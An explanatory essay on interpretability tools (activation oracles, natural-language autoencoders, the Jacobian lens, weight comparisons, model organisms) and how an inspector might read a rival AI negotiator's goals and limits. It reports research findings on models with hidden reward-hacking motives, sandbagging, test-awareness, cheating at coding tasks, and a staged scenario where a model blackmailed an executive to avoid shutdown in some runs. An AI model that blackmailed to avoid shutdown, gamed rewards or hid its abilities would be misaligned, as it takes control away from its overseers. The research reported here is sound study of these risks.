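An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) build one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to inspect. An inspector can then ask the oracle about a suspect model's activations.

1. The inspector runs the suspect model on a prompt and records activations from one layer.
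2. It writes a prompt for the oracle that contains a question and a placeholder for each recorded activation.
3. As the oracle processes this prompt, the inspector adds each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle answers in ordinary words.

The third step rescales the recorded activation v to the length of the oracle's activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

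If v is (3, 4), its length is 5. If h has length 10, the inspector adds (6, 8), which points in the same direction as v but has the same length as h. This scaling keeps an unusually large or small activation from disrupting the oracle.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions behind a conversation. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text or predicted the words just before or after the recorded activations. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion weights took ten hours on a single high-end processor, which a bargaining company could easily afford. An oracle trained on a model also worked on fine-tuned versions of that model without further training.

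In one test, each suspect model had learned to help users guess a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In a second test, the suspect models secretly followed coded instructions in their prompts, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracles read a word in the first test and an instruction for one conversation in the second, neither of which is a lasting aim.

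Oracles can also extract facts from fine-tuned models, though not very well. Karvonen and colleagues taught several models facts about invented people, such as their favourite food. Oracles for the open models recovered about 14% of the facts from a prompt that gave only the person's name. The models answered more than 80% correctly when asked directly, so asking a model is usually easier if it isn't hiding something.

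Oracles rarely answer "I don't know." Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their own oracles' scores by 10 percentage points. They also warn that a question can suggest its answer. If an inspector asks whether a seller is planning to lie about its costs, the oracle may just give a plausible reply. A negative answer isn't reliable either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so a concept may be present in the activations even if the oracle can't put it into words.

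### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder describes a model's activations without the user having to ask a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two modified copies of the model being inspected. One copy, the verbaliser, takes an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

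The quality of the reconstruction is

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

A reconstructor that always outputs the mean scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If the average squared distance from the mean is 1 and the average squared error is 0.3, the score is 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments, some verbalisers began to write gibberish that the reconstructor could still use. To prevent this, the team first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The resulting descriptions are readable but often contain invented details. For example, when given a passage about Korean history, the verbaliser might mention a source that isn't in the passage. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about specific details,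 and claims repeated in the descriptions for several nearby words were more likely to be true.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of the method on the model from the 2025 audit. An AI auditor using this tool found the model's hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of runs, without any training data. With other interpretability tools instead, it succeeded in less than 3% of runs. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier 13% and 42%, because the auditor and software were different.

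In a typical successful run, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the reply, and applied the autoencoder to that reply. The autoencoder's descriptions linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. The auditor therefore found the habit from the model's output and used the autoencoder to find the knowledge behind it. Under the grading rules, the auditor won if it showed that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon. Showing this doesn't establish how strongly the model pursues a high score when that conflicts with something else.

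The result also depended on which layer the team examined. Descriptions from an autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model bias, while those from one for a later layer mentioned only individual habits. The verbaliser started as a copy of the suspect model, so its descriptions may have reflected what it had learned from the invented documents as well as the activations. An inspector with the weights could make such a copy too, but should be careful about treating its descriptions as a direct reading of what the suspect model was computing.

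### Readings before the release of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders in its pre-release safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

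In another case, the team rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the mismatch. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. References to deception appeared only at the point where it gave the number, so the team concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

The autoencoders also showed that the model often treated a situation as a test without saying so. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, Anthropic found signs of this in 26% of cases, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on its website. Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure by rewriting tests to look more realistic. It fell or stayed the same in all eleven sets they tried. They caution that the percentages are useful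 for comparing situations but don't measure how confident the model is.

All three cases concern a belief about the present situation: who the user is, what the right answer is, or whether the conversation is real. Such beliefs matter to an inspector who stages a mock negotiation with a private copy of a counterpart. If the copy recognises the test, its behaviour may reveal little about how it would act in a real negotiation.

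### The "global workspace" and what a model is disposed to say

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a simpler way to turn activations into words, called the Jacobian lens. The lens shows which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later.

To build the lens, the researchers calculate how a small change to an activation h in one layer would affect the final layer, at the current word and at every later one. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives a matrix J. Multiplying an activation by J, and then applying the model's usual last step, produces a ranked list of words:

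word scores = W × norm(Jh),

where W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into words, and "norm" is a standard rescaling.

Averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text. Suppose a small push to the model's activations along some direction raises the score of "discount" by 3 in one text, 1 in another and 2 in a third. The average is 2, so activations along that direction generally make the model more likely to say "discount", even if it never says it in the current conversation.

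Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these activations to the global workspace in neuroscience, a theorized system that makes a small amount of information available to many brain processes at once. Changing the activations alters the model's reasoning. In one example, a prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and "spider" appears in the lens. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

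The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. As the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 when the researchers removed the patterns for words such as "fake". The words "leverage" and "threat" therefore showed that the model had recognised an opportunity, not that it aimed to use it. A bargainer who saw "leverage" in a counterpart's activations could easily mistake that recognition for an aim.

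Words can also come from the model's instructions. In a case similar to the rigged calculator, the word "hiding" appeared before the wrong result arrived, probably because the instructions had described the tool's results as private.

The lens often ranked "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words at the start of replies by the model from the 2025 audit, even when the question was just "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared for a version of the model without the hidden objective. The words appeared whether or not the question gave the model anything to exploit, so this is the closest any of these methods has come to reading an aim that holds across situations.

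But these two words don't show that the model has a goal. A model could represent reward-model bias because it exploits such biases, avoids them or has just read a lot about them. The researchers also knew which words to look for. In a second experiment, on a model that had learned to cheat at programming tasks, the lens produced words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of ordinary coding answers. It already did so after the model had read documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat regularly. The lens may therefore have picked up knowledge of cheating as well as a disposition to cheat. It found nothing on questions that didn't involve code.

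The lens may also miss well-practised behaviour. Anthropic estimates that the patterns the lens detects account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and the model can write fluently and recall facts without them. An agent trained through thousands of negotiations to refuse the first offer might do so without any related word appearing in the lens's output.

### Comparing two versions of a model

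If a company has built its negotiator by fine-tuning a public model, an inspector can subtract the public weights from the company's to see what changed. Often the company has trained only an adapter, which makes the difference easier to study. An adapter represents the change to a matrix as the product of two much narrower ones. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million weights, but an adapter of width 64, as used in AuditBench, represents the change with 2 × 64 × 1,000 = 128,000 numbers.

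Researchers have tried to read the weight differences that fine-tuning produces, as in the WeightBench task on fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues also cite work by Goel and colleagues, who trained models to describe what an adapter does. These methods have an advantage because any trait they find in the differences came from the fine-tuning. In Kundu's experiments, a comparison also helped Claude identify the sycophantic models from their weights alone.

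Another approach is to run the model before and after fine-tuning on the same prompt and subtract one set of activations from the other. This removes much of the prompt's effect, so the difference mostly reflects the fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues gave an activation oracle these differences for six models that had learned to give bad medical advice, give risky financial advice or encourage dangerous sports. An AI auditor then used the oracle's answers to guess what was unusual about each model.

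The average score was 2 out of 5, about the same as for an earlier method that needed separate tuning for each task. A score of 2 meant that the auditor had identified the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky finance. A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model more generally. Most of these models behaved normally outside their subject, so there may have been little for the oracle to find beyond a topic or, at most, a narrow habit.

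Knowing only the topic of a rival agent's fine-tuning could still help a bargainer. If the bargainer learned that the rival had fine-tuned its agent on disputes over licence fees, it could expect prepared tactics on that subject, but it would need to find out whether the agent had learned to settle early or hold out.

These tests also favour the inspector because each model had learned one narrow behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, so the behaviour may be easier to detect than a goal that developed gradually. A separate problem for all the methods described here is that planted goals may not resemble natural ones.

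Comparing the two versions also misses whatever they share. For example, the public model might already have preferred a quick agreement to a profitable one. If the company's training didn't change this, the comparison wouldn't reveal the preference, though it might be the most valuable thing the inspector could learn about its counterpart.

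## Can a reading of strength or goals be checked against the truth?

If a counterpart's model writes a program that passes hidden tests, an inspector knows the model can write such a program, whatever the probes or weight readings suggested. A failure would prove much less, since an untried prompt might still bring out the ability.

The success must not depend on luck or outside help. A model that guesses has a one in four chance of getting a four-option question right, but only about a one in a million chance of getting ten in a row right. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) excludes lucky guesses by setting a minimum success rate for a task to count as a stable capability. A single failure can also mislead. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a model may fail an item because the wording is ambiguous or because the software misread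 its answer.

Goals have no equivalent of the hidden tests. Suppose the counterpart refuses an offer of 45% of a prize in a mock negotiation. It may care a great deal about the prize, overestimate its chance of winning in court, or have a habit of refusing first offers. More negotiations would rule out some of these explanations, but others would remain even if the inspector knew everything the counterpart would ever do.

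### Two sets of rewards with the same best choices

Reinforcement learning represents a goal as a reward, a number that the agent receives at each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation, and the best policy gives the highest total reward. Each step of delay usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, such as 0.9, so later rewards count for less.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that very different rewards can have the same best policy. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation, and whenever the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, add

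γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. The best policy stays the same.

For example, suppose an agent can settle a dispute immediately for a reward of 5, or keep talking for a reward of −1 and then close a deal for a reward of 8. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 during the talks and 0 at the start and the end.

| Step | Original reward | Modified reward |
|---|---|---|
| Settle at once | 5 | 5 + 0 − 0 = 5 |
| Keep talking | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 8 |
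| Close the deal after talking | 8 | 8 + 0 − 10 = −2 |

Talking and then closing is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 under the original reward and 8 + 0.9 × (−2) = 6.2 under the modified one. Both agents keep talking and then close the deal, even though the modified reward reverses which step is rewarded and which is penalized.

The proof is short. If the agent passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions to its total reward are

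(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way. If Φ is 0 at the end, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This depends only on where the agent started, so every plan gains or loses the same amount and their order doesn't change.

Other additions can change what the agent does. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles near the starting point.

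If a bargainer always makes the best choice for its goal, this kind of ambiguity is harmless. Either agent in the table would settle at once only for 6.2 or more, so the inspector can predict its reservation value without knowing whether it enjoys talking. The ambiguity is much worse if the agent can make mistakes.

### Separating a goal from the way an agent pursues it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. It describes an agent as a reward R combined with a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to work out both p and R from it.

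Take an agent with two possible actions, accepting an offer and refusing it, which always refuses. At least three explanations fit.

| Reward for refusing | Reward for accepting | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Chooses the action with the highest reward |
| −1 | 0 | Chooses the action with the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Always refuses, whatever the rewards |

In the first row the agent wants to refuse, in the second it wants to accept but always does the opposite of what it wants, and in the third it wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward can fit any policy, because a possible planner could ignore the reward and still produce that policy.

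The second row is implausible as a description of a commercial negotiator, but less extreme cases matter a lot. Suppose two counterparts both refuse anything below half the prize. One thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning a fight and puts the relative cost of fighting at 0.1. The other thinks its chance is 0.9 and puts the cost at 0.4. If the true chance is 0.6 and the inspector can prove it to both of them, the first should still hold out for 0.5, while the second should now accept 0.2, so the inspector would gain a lot by knowing which one it faced.

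Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, including how it would respond to such proof. A real inspector has seen only a sample of the agent's behaviour and wants to know its goal in order to predict the rest.

### Ways to narrow the possibilities

Choosing the simplest explanation would favour the three odd ones in the table over a realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Each of the odd explanations adds almost nothing to the length of a description of the behaviour itself, and reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a couple of minus signs. A realistic account of a person would be much longer because it would have to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would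 pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This part of their argument is weaker than the theorem. Program length depends on the programming language, and they conjecture, with supporting examples, that realistic explanations are longer. But their point about the minus signs is hard to dispute, so simplicity alone gives an observer little reason to prefer a goal to its exact opposite.

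Another reply is to watch the agent in more varied situations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) cites two studies that reduced the ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this can work for agents that always choose well, but a flawed planner can make the same kinds of mistakes in every situation. The observer must therefore make an assumption about how rational the agent is. They think people make such assumptions all the time, which would explain why people often agree about what someone else wants.

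An inspector could reasonably assume that a company would not send a negotiator that systematically worked against its own aims. That assumption rules out the second row of the table, but not overconfidence, which is common in otherwise competent negotiators. To detect overconfidence, the inspector could give a private copy of the counterpart new evidence about its chances and see whether its demands fall.

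The third reply is to look inside the agent, since the theorem concerns only behaviour. If an inspector found an estimate of the chance of winning in the counterpart's activations, and raising that estimate also raised the counterpart's demands, overconfidence would be much easier to tell from determination. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, warn that a pattern in behaviour need not have a single internal cause. Their example is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each one by searching possible continuations, without any component that represents discovered attacks. A negotiator could likewise be consistently stubborn without any component that represents stubbornness.

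Researchers also need to check internal evidence, such as a pattern of activations that seems to represent a goal, by testing the method that found it on models whose goals are already known. At present, those are mostly models in which someone has planted a goal.

### Planted goals as an answer key

Model organisms take their name from biology, where researchers study a few species partly to learn about others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), philosophers ask how these species represent other systems and what justifies choosing them. The same questions arise for AI model organisms. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes organisms that researchers make as hard as possible, to test a method's limits, from those that should resemble real cases. The very hard ones don't need to be realistic, but realism is essential if a bargainer wants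 to use success rates on planted goals to estimate how often a method would find a rival's real ones.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (ICLR 2026), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a serious problem with how realistic model organisms are. They studied 33 organisms, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They averaged the difference in activations between each organism and its original model over 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, separately for each of the first five tokens.

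The text had nothing to do with the planted subject, but when the team turned these average differences into words, they got "Culinary" for one cake-baking model. The team also added the average difference to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The model wrote about high-growth stocks.

An AI investigator with this information and five chances to question the models identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. A version that could only chat identified it for 39%, even with 50 chances. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind, and training on a broader specialist field left a weaker trace.

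Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training example is about cakes, so the model can do slightly better on them by representing cakes all the time. When the team removed the trace, all three models tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data made the trace much weaker. When half the data was unrelated text, the investigators on average no longer identified even the general subject. In one small Llama model, mixing also weakened the planted belief.

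High success rates on narrowly trained model organisms probably overstate what an inspector would achieve if a rival's negotiator learned its goals through broad training that also taught it many other things. The rates may still be a fair guide if the rival fine-tuned a public model only on disputes over licence fees.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the training method matters. The researchers planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models, using seven training methods for each habit. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. AuditBench did not control for this, so some of its models may have been easier to audit just because their behaviour was stronger.

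Even with this control, some models were much easier to read than others. The most realistic method, which worked the habit into the data for one stage of the model's original training, produced some of the hardest models to read. Models that had learned the habit by copying another model's answers were also hard to read. Activation oracles identified the habit in these models 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. Mixing in unrelated data hid the habit less reliably than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using oracles, it made the habit harder to identify in two, easier in two, and about the same in four.

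Planting a trait can also damage a model and make it harder to read. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The published versions had become noticeably worse at ordinary conversation. They retrained the models with a gentler method and tried to recover the rules with the logit lens, a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens. The lens's ability to recover the rules improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Across 19 models from the *Lottery* collection, the correlation between a model's general knowledge and how well the lens worked was 0.76.

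The damage may extend to goals. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that almost all the organisms it tested had less coherent preferences than the models they came from. If an organism's choices are inconsistent, finding its planted goal is weak evidence that the same method would find a goal that a capable agent pursues consistently. Some organisms also revealed what they were trained on. In one group of AuditBench models based on Qwen, 15.2% of answers mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the training documents, sometimes in reply to unrelated prompts. In the comments, one of AuditBench's developers replied that the benchmark's main results came from Llama models. The developer added that an unusual training format probably explained the broken reasoning that Arcadia Alignment had also seen in the Qwen versions.

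So the success rates from the earlier audits could be too high, because traces and leaks make planted goals easier to find, or too low, because damage can make them harder to find. Traces seem to be the bigger problem when comparing two versions of a model, because they show up so clearly in the comparison.

### How would anyone test a bluff detector?

A bargainer would especially like a device that detects bluffs. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers can't yet show that such a device works, because they lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty.

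Part of the difficulty is telling strategic deception from learned habit. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside. Smith and colleagues want a detector for the poker player's kind of deception, but many test models may be closer to the dog. One learned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice, which it could probably do without considering what Alice would believe.

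Researchers can distinguish a habit of making a false claim from an attempt to influence the target's beliefs by changing what the target knows. Suppose a seller claims that its goods cost $2 to make when they cost $1. If it repeats the claim to a buyer who has already seen the real cost on an invoice, the claim looks like a habit, because a seller trying to influence the buyer's beliefs would probably try something else.

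A model may also say something false because it is playing a role. In one honesty test, the prompt tells the model that it is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and expression, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to write such prompts, it often named an AI researcher. A mock negotiation has the same weakness, since a model that overstates its costs may only be playing a tough seller.

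Prompts can also change what a model believes, or at least how it behaves. When the team told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very difficult to get it to say otherwise. A researcher who labelled its answers as lies could be wrong, because Gemini may have believed them. If a company gives its negotiator a false figure for its costs, the negotiator may repeat the figure honestly, in which case even a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

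Model organisms don't solve these problems in the way Smith and colleagues had hoped, because fine-tuning trains a model's actions directly and its beliefs only indirectly, if at all. To confirm that a model has acquired a planted belief, researchers have to question it and watch what it does, as they would with any other model. If they also train it to hide the belief, questioning is no longer a useful check. The best remaining option is to plant beliefs that affect other behaviour. For example, a model that hides its belief that the user is a woman may still reveal it in its advice.

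Researchers can also label deception using the model's written reasoning, which sometimes states an intention to deceive. These labels are clear, but a detector tested only on such cases might fail on a model that doesn't write down its plans.

The paper describes better prospects for checking agents that take real actions, because their actions can contradict their words. This happens often in bargaining. If a seller says it can't go below $1.95 and then accepts $1.40 though nothing else has changed, its first statement was almost certainly false. Researchers can use such contradictions to label false claims about limits, but they can't tell from them whether the seller was calculating or following a habit.

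### A difference of kind or degree?

Tests of capability elicitation also rely on model organisms, in this case password-locked models. Smith and colleagues think some of these models hide their abilities almost by reflex, so success at unlocking them may also overstate what would work on a real counterpart. Greenblatt and colleagues partly addressed the worry about late fine-tuning by locking some models during their original training. The results were broadly similar, though only on a toy task.

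When a model has been trained to hide an ability until it is given a password, researchers can enter the password to see the true ability. They can at least count how often a planted habit appears. They have no comparable way to make a model display its goal, and the training record shows only what the researchers were trying to teach.

The contrast is also less sharp for failures. A clean success proves that a model has an ability, whatever its goals are, but a model that fails a test may be unable to do the task or may be holding back, which can serve a goal. The sandbagging audit showed that investigators can find it hard to tell the two apart. Any claim that a counterpart is weak therefore depends partly on what it is trying to do.

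Claims about a model's capabilities and claims about its goals also differ in logical form. A model has a capability if at least one fair procedure gets it to do the task, so a single example is enough to prove the claim. A claim about its goal covers every situation, including untested ones, so no number of examples can prove it. A single exception doesn't disprove it either, because the model may have made a mistake.

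For a bargainer, the difference between checking strength and checking goals is partly one of degree, because a single success isn't enough to estimate p, the chance of winning. If the counterpart wins 60 of 100 mock contests, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 5 percentage points, so its true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. More contests would narrow this range, if they resemble the real one. Running the same negotiation another hundred times would show more precisely how often the counterpart refuses an offer of 45%, but not whether it refuses out of determination or overconfidence. To find that out, the inspector has to change something that would affect a determined counterpart differently from an overconfident one, such as the evidence it has about its own strength.

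## Is a reservation value stored in the weights?

A reservation value usually isn't stored in the weights. In most negotiation experiments from 2026, researchers write the value into the agent's private instructions and give the same model a different one for the next negotiation.

In TERMS-Bench, a test introduced in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models each negotiated a price 1,800 times against a simulated opponent. The researchers set new limits for every negotiation and told the agent only its own. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five models and put each agent's limit in its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. They set each seller's limit at random between 60% and 90% of the product's lowest past price. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu,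 Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller to deal with several buyers at once. They included the seller's minimum price in its input and reduced its reward when it went below that price.

An inspector with only the weights of one of these agents could not find its limit, because the limit arrives when a negotiation begins.

### One model, many limits

Suppose a company's agent is selling a used machine, and another buyer has already offered 40. The agent should refuse to sell for less than 40. If the other buyer had offered 70, the agent should refuse to sell for less than 70. The weights are the same in both cases, so a single stored number would be wrong in at least one of them.

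The reservation value r is therefore better written as a function,

r = f(outside options, instructions, beliefs, deadline).

Training can fix the function f, but the four inputs come from the situation. A simple version for a seller is

r = max(m, q × δᵗ × o),

where m is the lowest price the owner allows, o is the other buyer's offer, q is the agent's estimate of the chance that this offer holds, and t is the number of weeks until that buyer can pay. The last quantity, δ, is the share of its value that a payment keeps for each week of delay. The table uses δ = 0.9 and, except in the last row, an owner who sets no minimum.

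| The seller's situation | Lowest price it should accept |
|---|---|
| Firm offer of 40, payable now | 40 |
| Firm offer of 70, payable now | 70 |
| Offer of 70 with a 50% chance of falling through | 35 |
| Firm offer of 70, payable in four weeks | 46 |
| The same offer, but the agent must sell this week | 0 |
| Firm offer of 70, payable now, and an owner who forbids selling below 75 | 75 |

Of the quantities in the formula, only δ, the agent's patience, could plausibly come from training alone. With δ = 0.99, the agent would refuse anything below 67 in the fourth row. Training could also fix an attitude to risk, which the formula leaves out. If an agent values sums of money by their square roots, an even chance of 70 or nothing is worth the same to it as a certain 17.5, because 0.5 × √70 = √17.5. In the third row, it would accept half as much as an agent that judges by the average payoff.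 When the alternative to a deal is a fight, p − c replaces the outside offer, and it also changes with the opponent and the stakes.

A reservation value can change during a negotiation. *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) tests AI sellers against simulated buyers. Each buyer's willingness to pay depends on its tastes and the product's features, minus a fatigue term that grows as the bargaining goes on. The buyers are simple programs that follow rules Lei chose, but anyone whose time is valuable might behave similarly.

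Knowing f would still help an inspector, who could then estimate the inputs from other sources. There is some evidence that models differ in f. Every model in TERMS-Bench received the same instructions for its role, yet each had a recognisable bargaining style that changed little across types of opponent. Some opened with an extreme price and held to it, while others conceded quickly. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Buchanan and Foster in which every model tested was risk-averse in economic decisions, but to very different degrees.

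Attitudes can also come from the instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) sets the agents' patience as part of the experiment and cautions that its results describe behaviour under a common set of prompts, not a built-in bargaining bias. The limit can also affect how an agent bargains. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with a budget at or above the retail price tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below their budget, while buyers with smaller budgets bargained harder. An inspector who tested a copy with one budget could misjudge how it would bargain with a different one.

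### How well models keep to an assigned limit

If the inspector learns the number in the instructions, it is usually a good guide to what the agent will do. In TERMS-Bench, seven of the 13 models never made a critical error, and the worst model made one in 2.06% of negotiations. Critical errors include breaking the model's limit, but also invalid actions and prices outside the permitted range, so some of these errors may have had nothing to do with limits.

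Bergemann and colleagues found similarly low rates. Each model broke its own limit in fewer than 1% of negotiations where a deal was possible. When no price could suit both sides, buyers broke their limits at most 0.4% of the time and sellers at most 2.3%.

These averages don't show the effect of a tough opponent. When no deal was possible and OpenAI's o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 agreed to sell at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. When o3 bargained with itself, the seller never agreed to a loss. The instructions followed the same template for every model and required the agent to check each price against its limit before acting, so the difference probably lies in the models. An inspector could therefore measure how firmly a model holds a limit by testing a private copy, even though the copy doesn't contain the limit itself. The inspector would have to run the copy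 against a strong bargainer, since a weak one would reveal little.

The models in that study date from 2025, but newer ones can fail in the same way. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept offers that would have lost it money, although it had access to its own cost or value. In one negotiation between two copies of the model, the seller's cost was 35 and the buyer's value was 41.4, so any price in between would have benefited both. A safeguard blocked the trade, and both agents got nothing.

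### Do models have stable preferences of their own?

An owner may also tell an agent to get a good deal without setting a limit. The deals it accepts then depend more on any preferences it acquired in training. If these preferences are stable, an inspector could measure them on a copy of the agent and use them to predict its walk-away point.

The best-known case for stable preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then looked for a set of scores, called utilities, that would explain the choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the model chooses x over y is

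P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the standard normal curve that converts a gap into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The larger the model, the better such scores explained its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from the models' activations. As models got larger, the probes came to predict choices almost as accurately as the fitted utilities did.

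Some of their measurements are close to what a bargainer needs. They calculated exchange rates between outcomes. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The cost of a fight relative to the value of a prize is also an exchange rate. In another experiment, models chose between $1,000 now and various sums 1 to 60 months later. The later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now is its reservation value for waiting. A hyperbolic curve, in which money n months away keeps 1/(1 + kn) of its value for some constant k, fitted GPT-4o's answers much better than a curve with a constant monthly discount. They left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

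In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) showed how much such results can depend on the format of the question. They asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose that answer in every comparison. In a separate test with survey questions, reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words often shifted models' responses by more than the typical difference between human respondents from different countries.

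This is a strong objection to the claim that GPT-4o values lives unequally, but forced choices are still relevant to bargaining. An agent facing a final offer must accept or reject it, so even a slight preference could decide its answer. But if a preference vanishes once the model can call two options equal, it is unlikely to make the model give up much money.

### Exchange rates that change with the task

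*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the utility experiment with five models and 50 outcomes, but varied the task around each choice. The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the exchange rates changed a lot. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. For money and human life, it was 1.89 times the lowest.

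A bargainer needs to know the exchange rate more than the order. The earlier party, with p = 0.6 and c = 0.1, has a reservation value of 0.5. If c were 2.47 times as large in another setting, the reservation value there would be about 0.35. The party would accept an offer of 0.4 in that setting but reject it in the original one, even though its weights and chance of winning were the same in both.

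The larger shifts that Trhlik and colleagues report, which reach a factor of 38 for the most unstable pairs, warrant caution because they calculate a rate by dividing one utility by another, and the result can change sharply when the second is near zero. They also can't tell whether a model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user expected, though either would make its behaviour hard for an inspector to predict. The most capable model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the most sensitive to the task, so more capable models may not be easier to predict.

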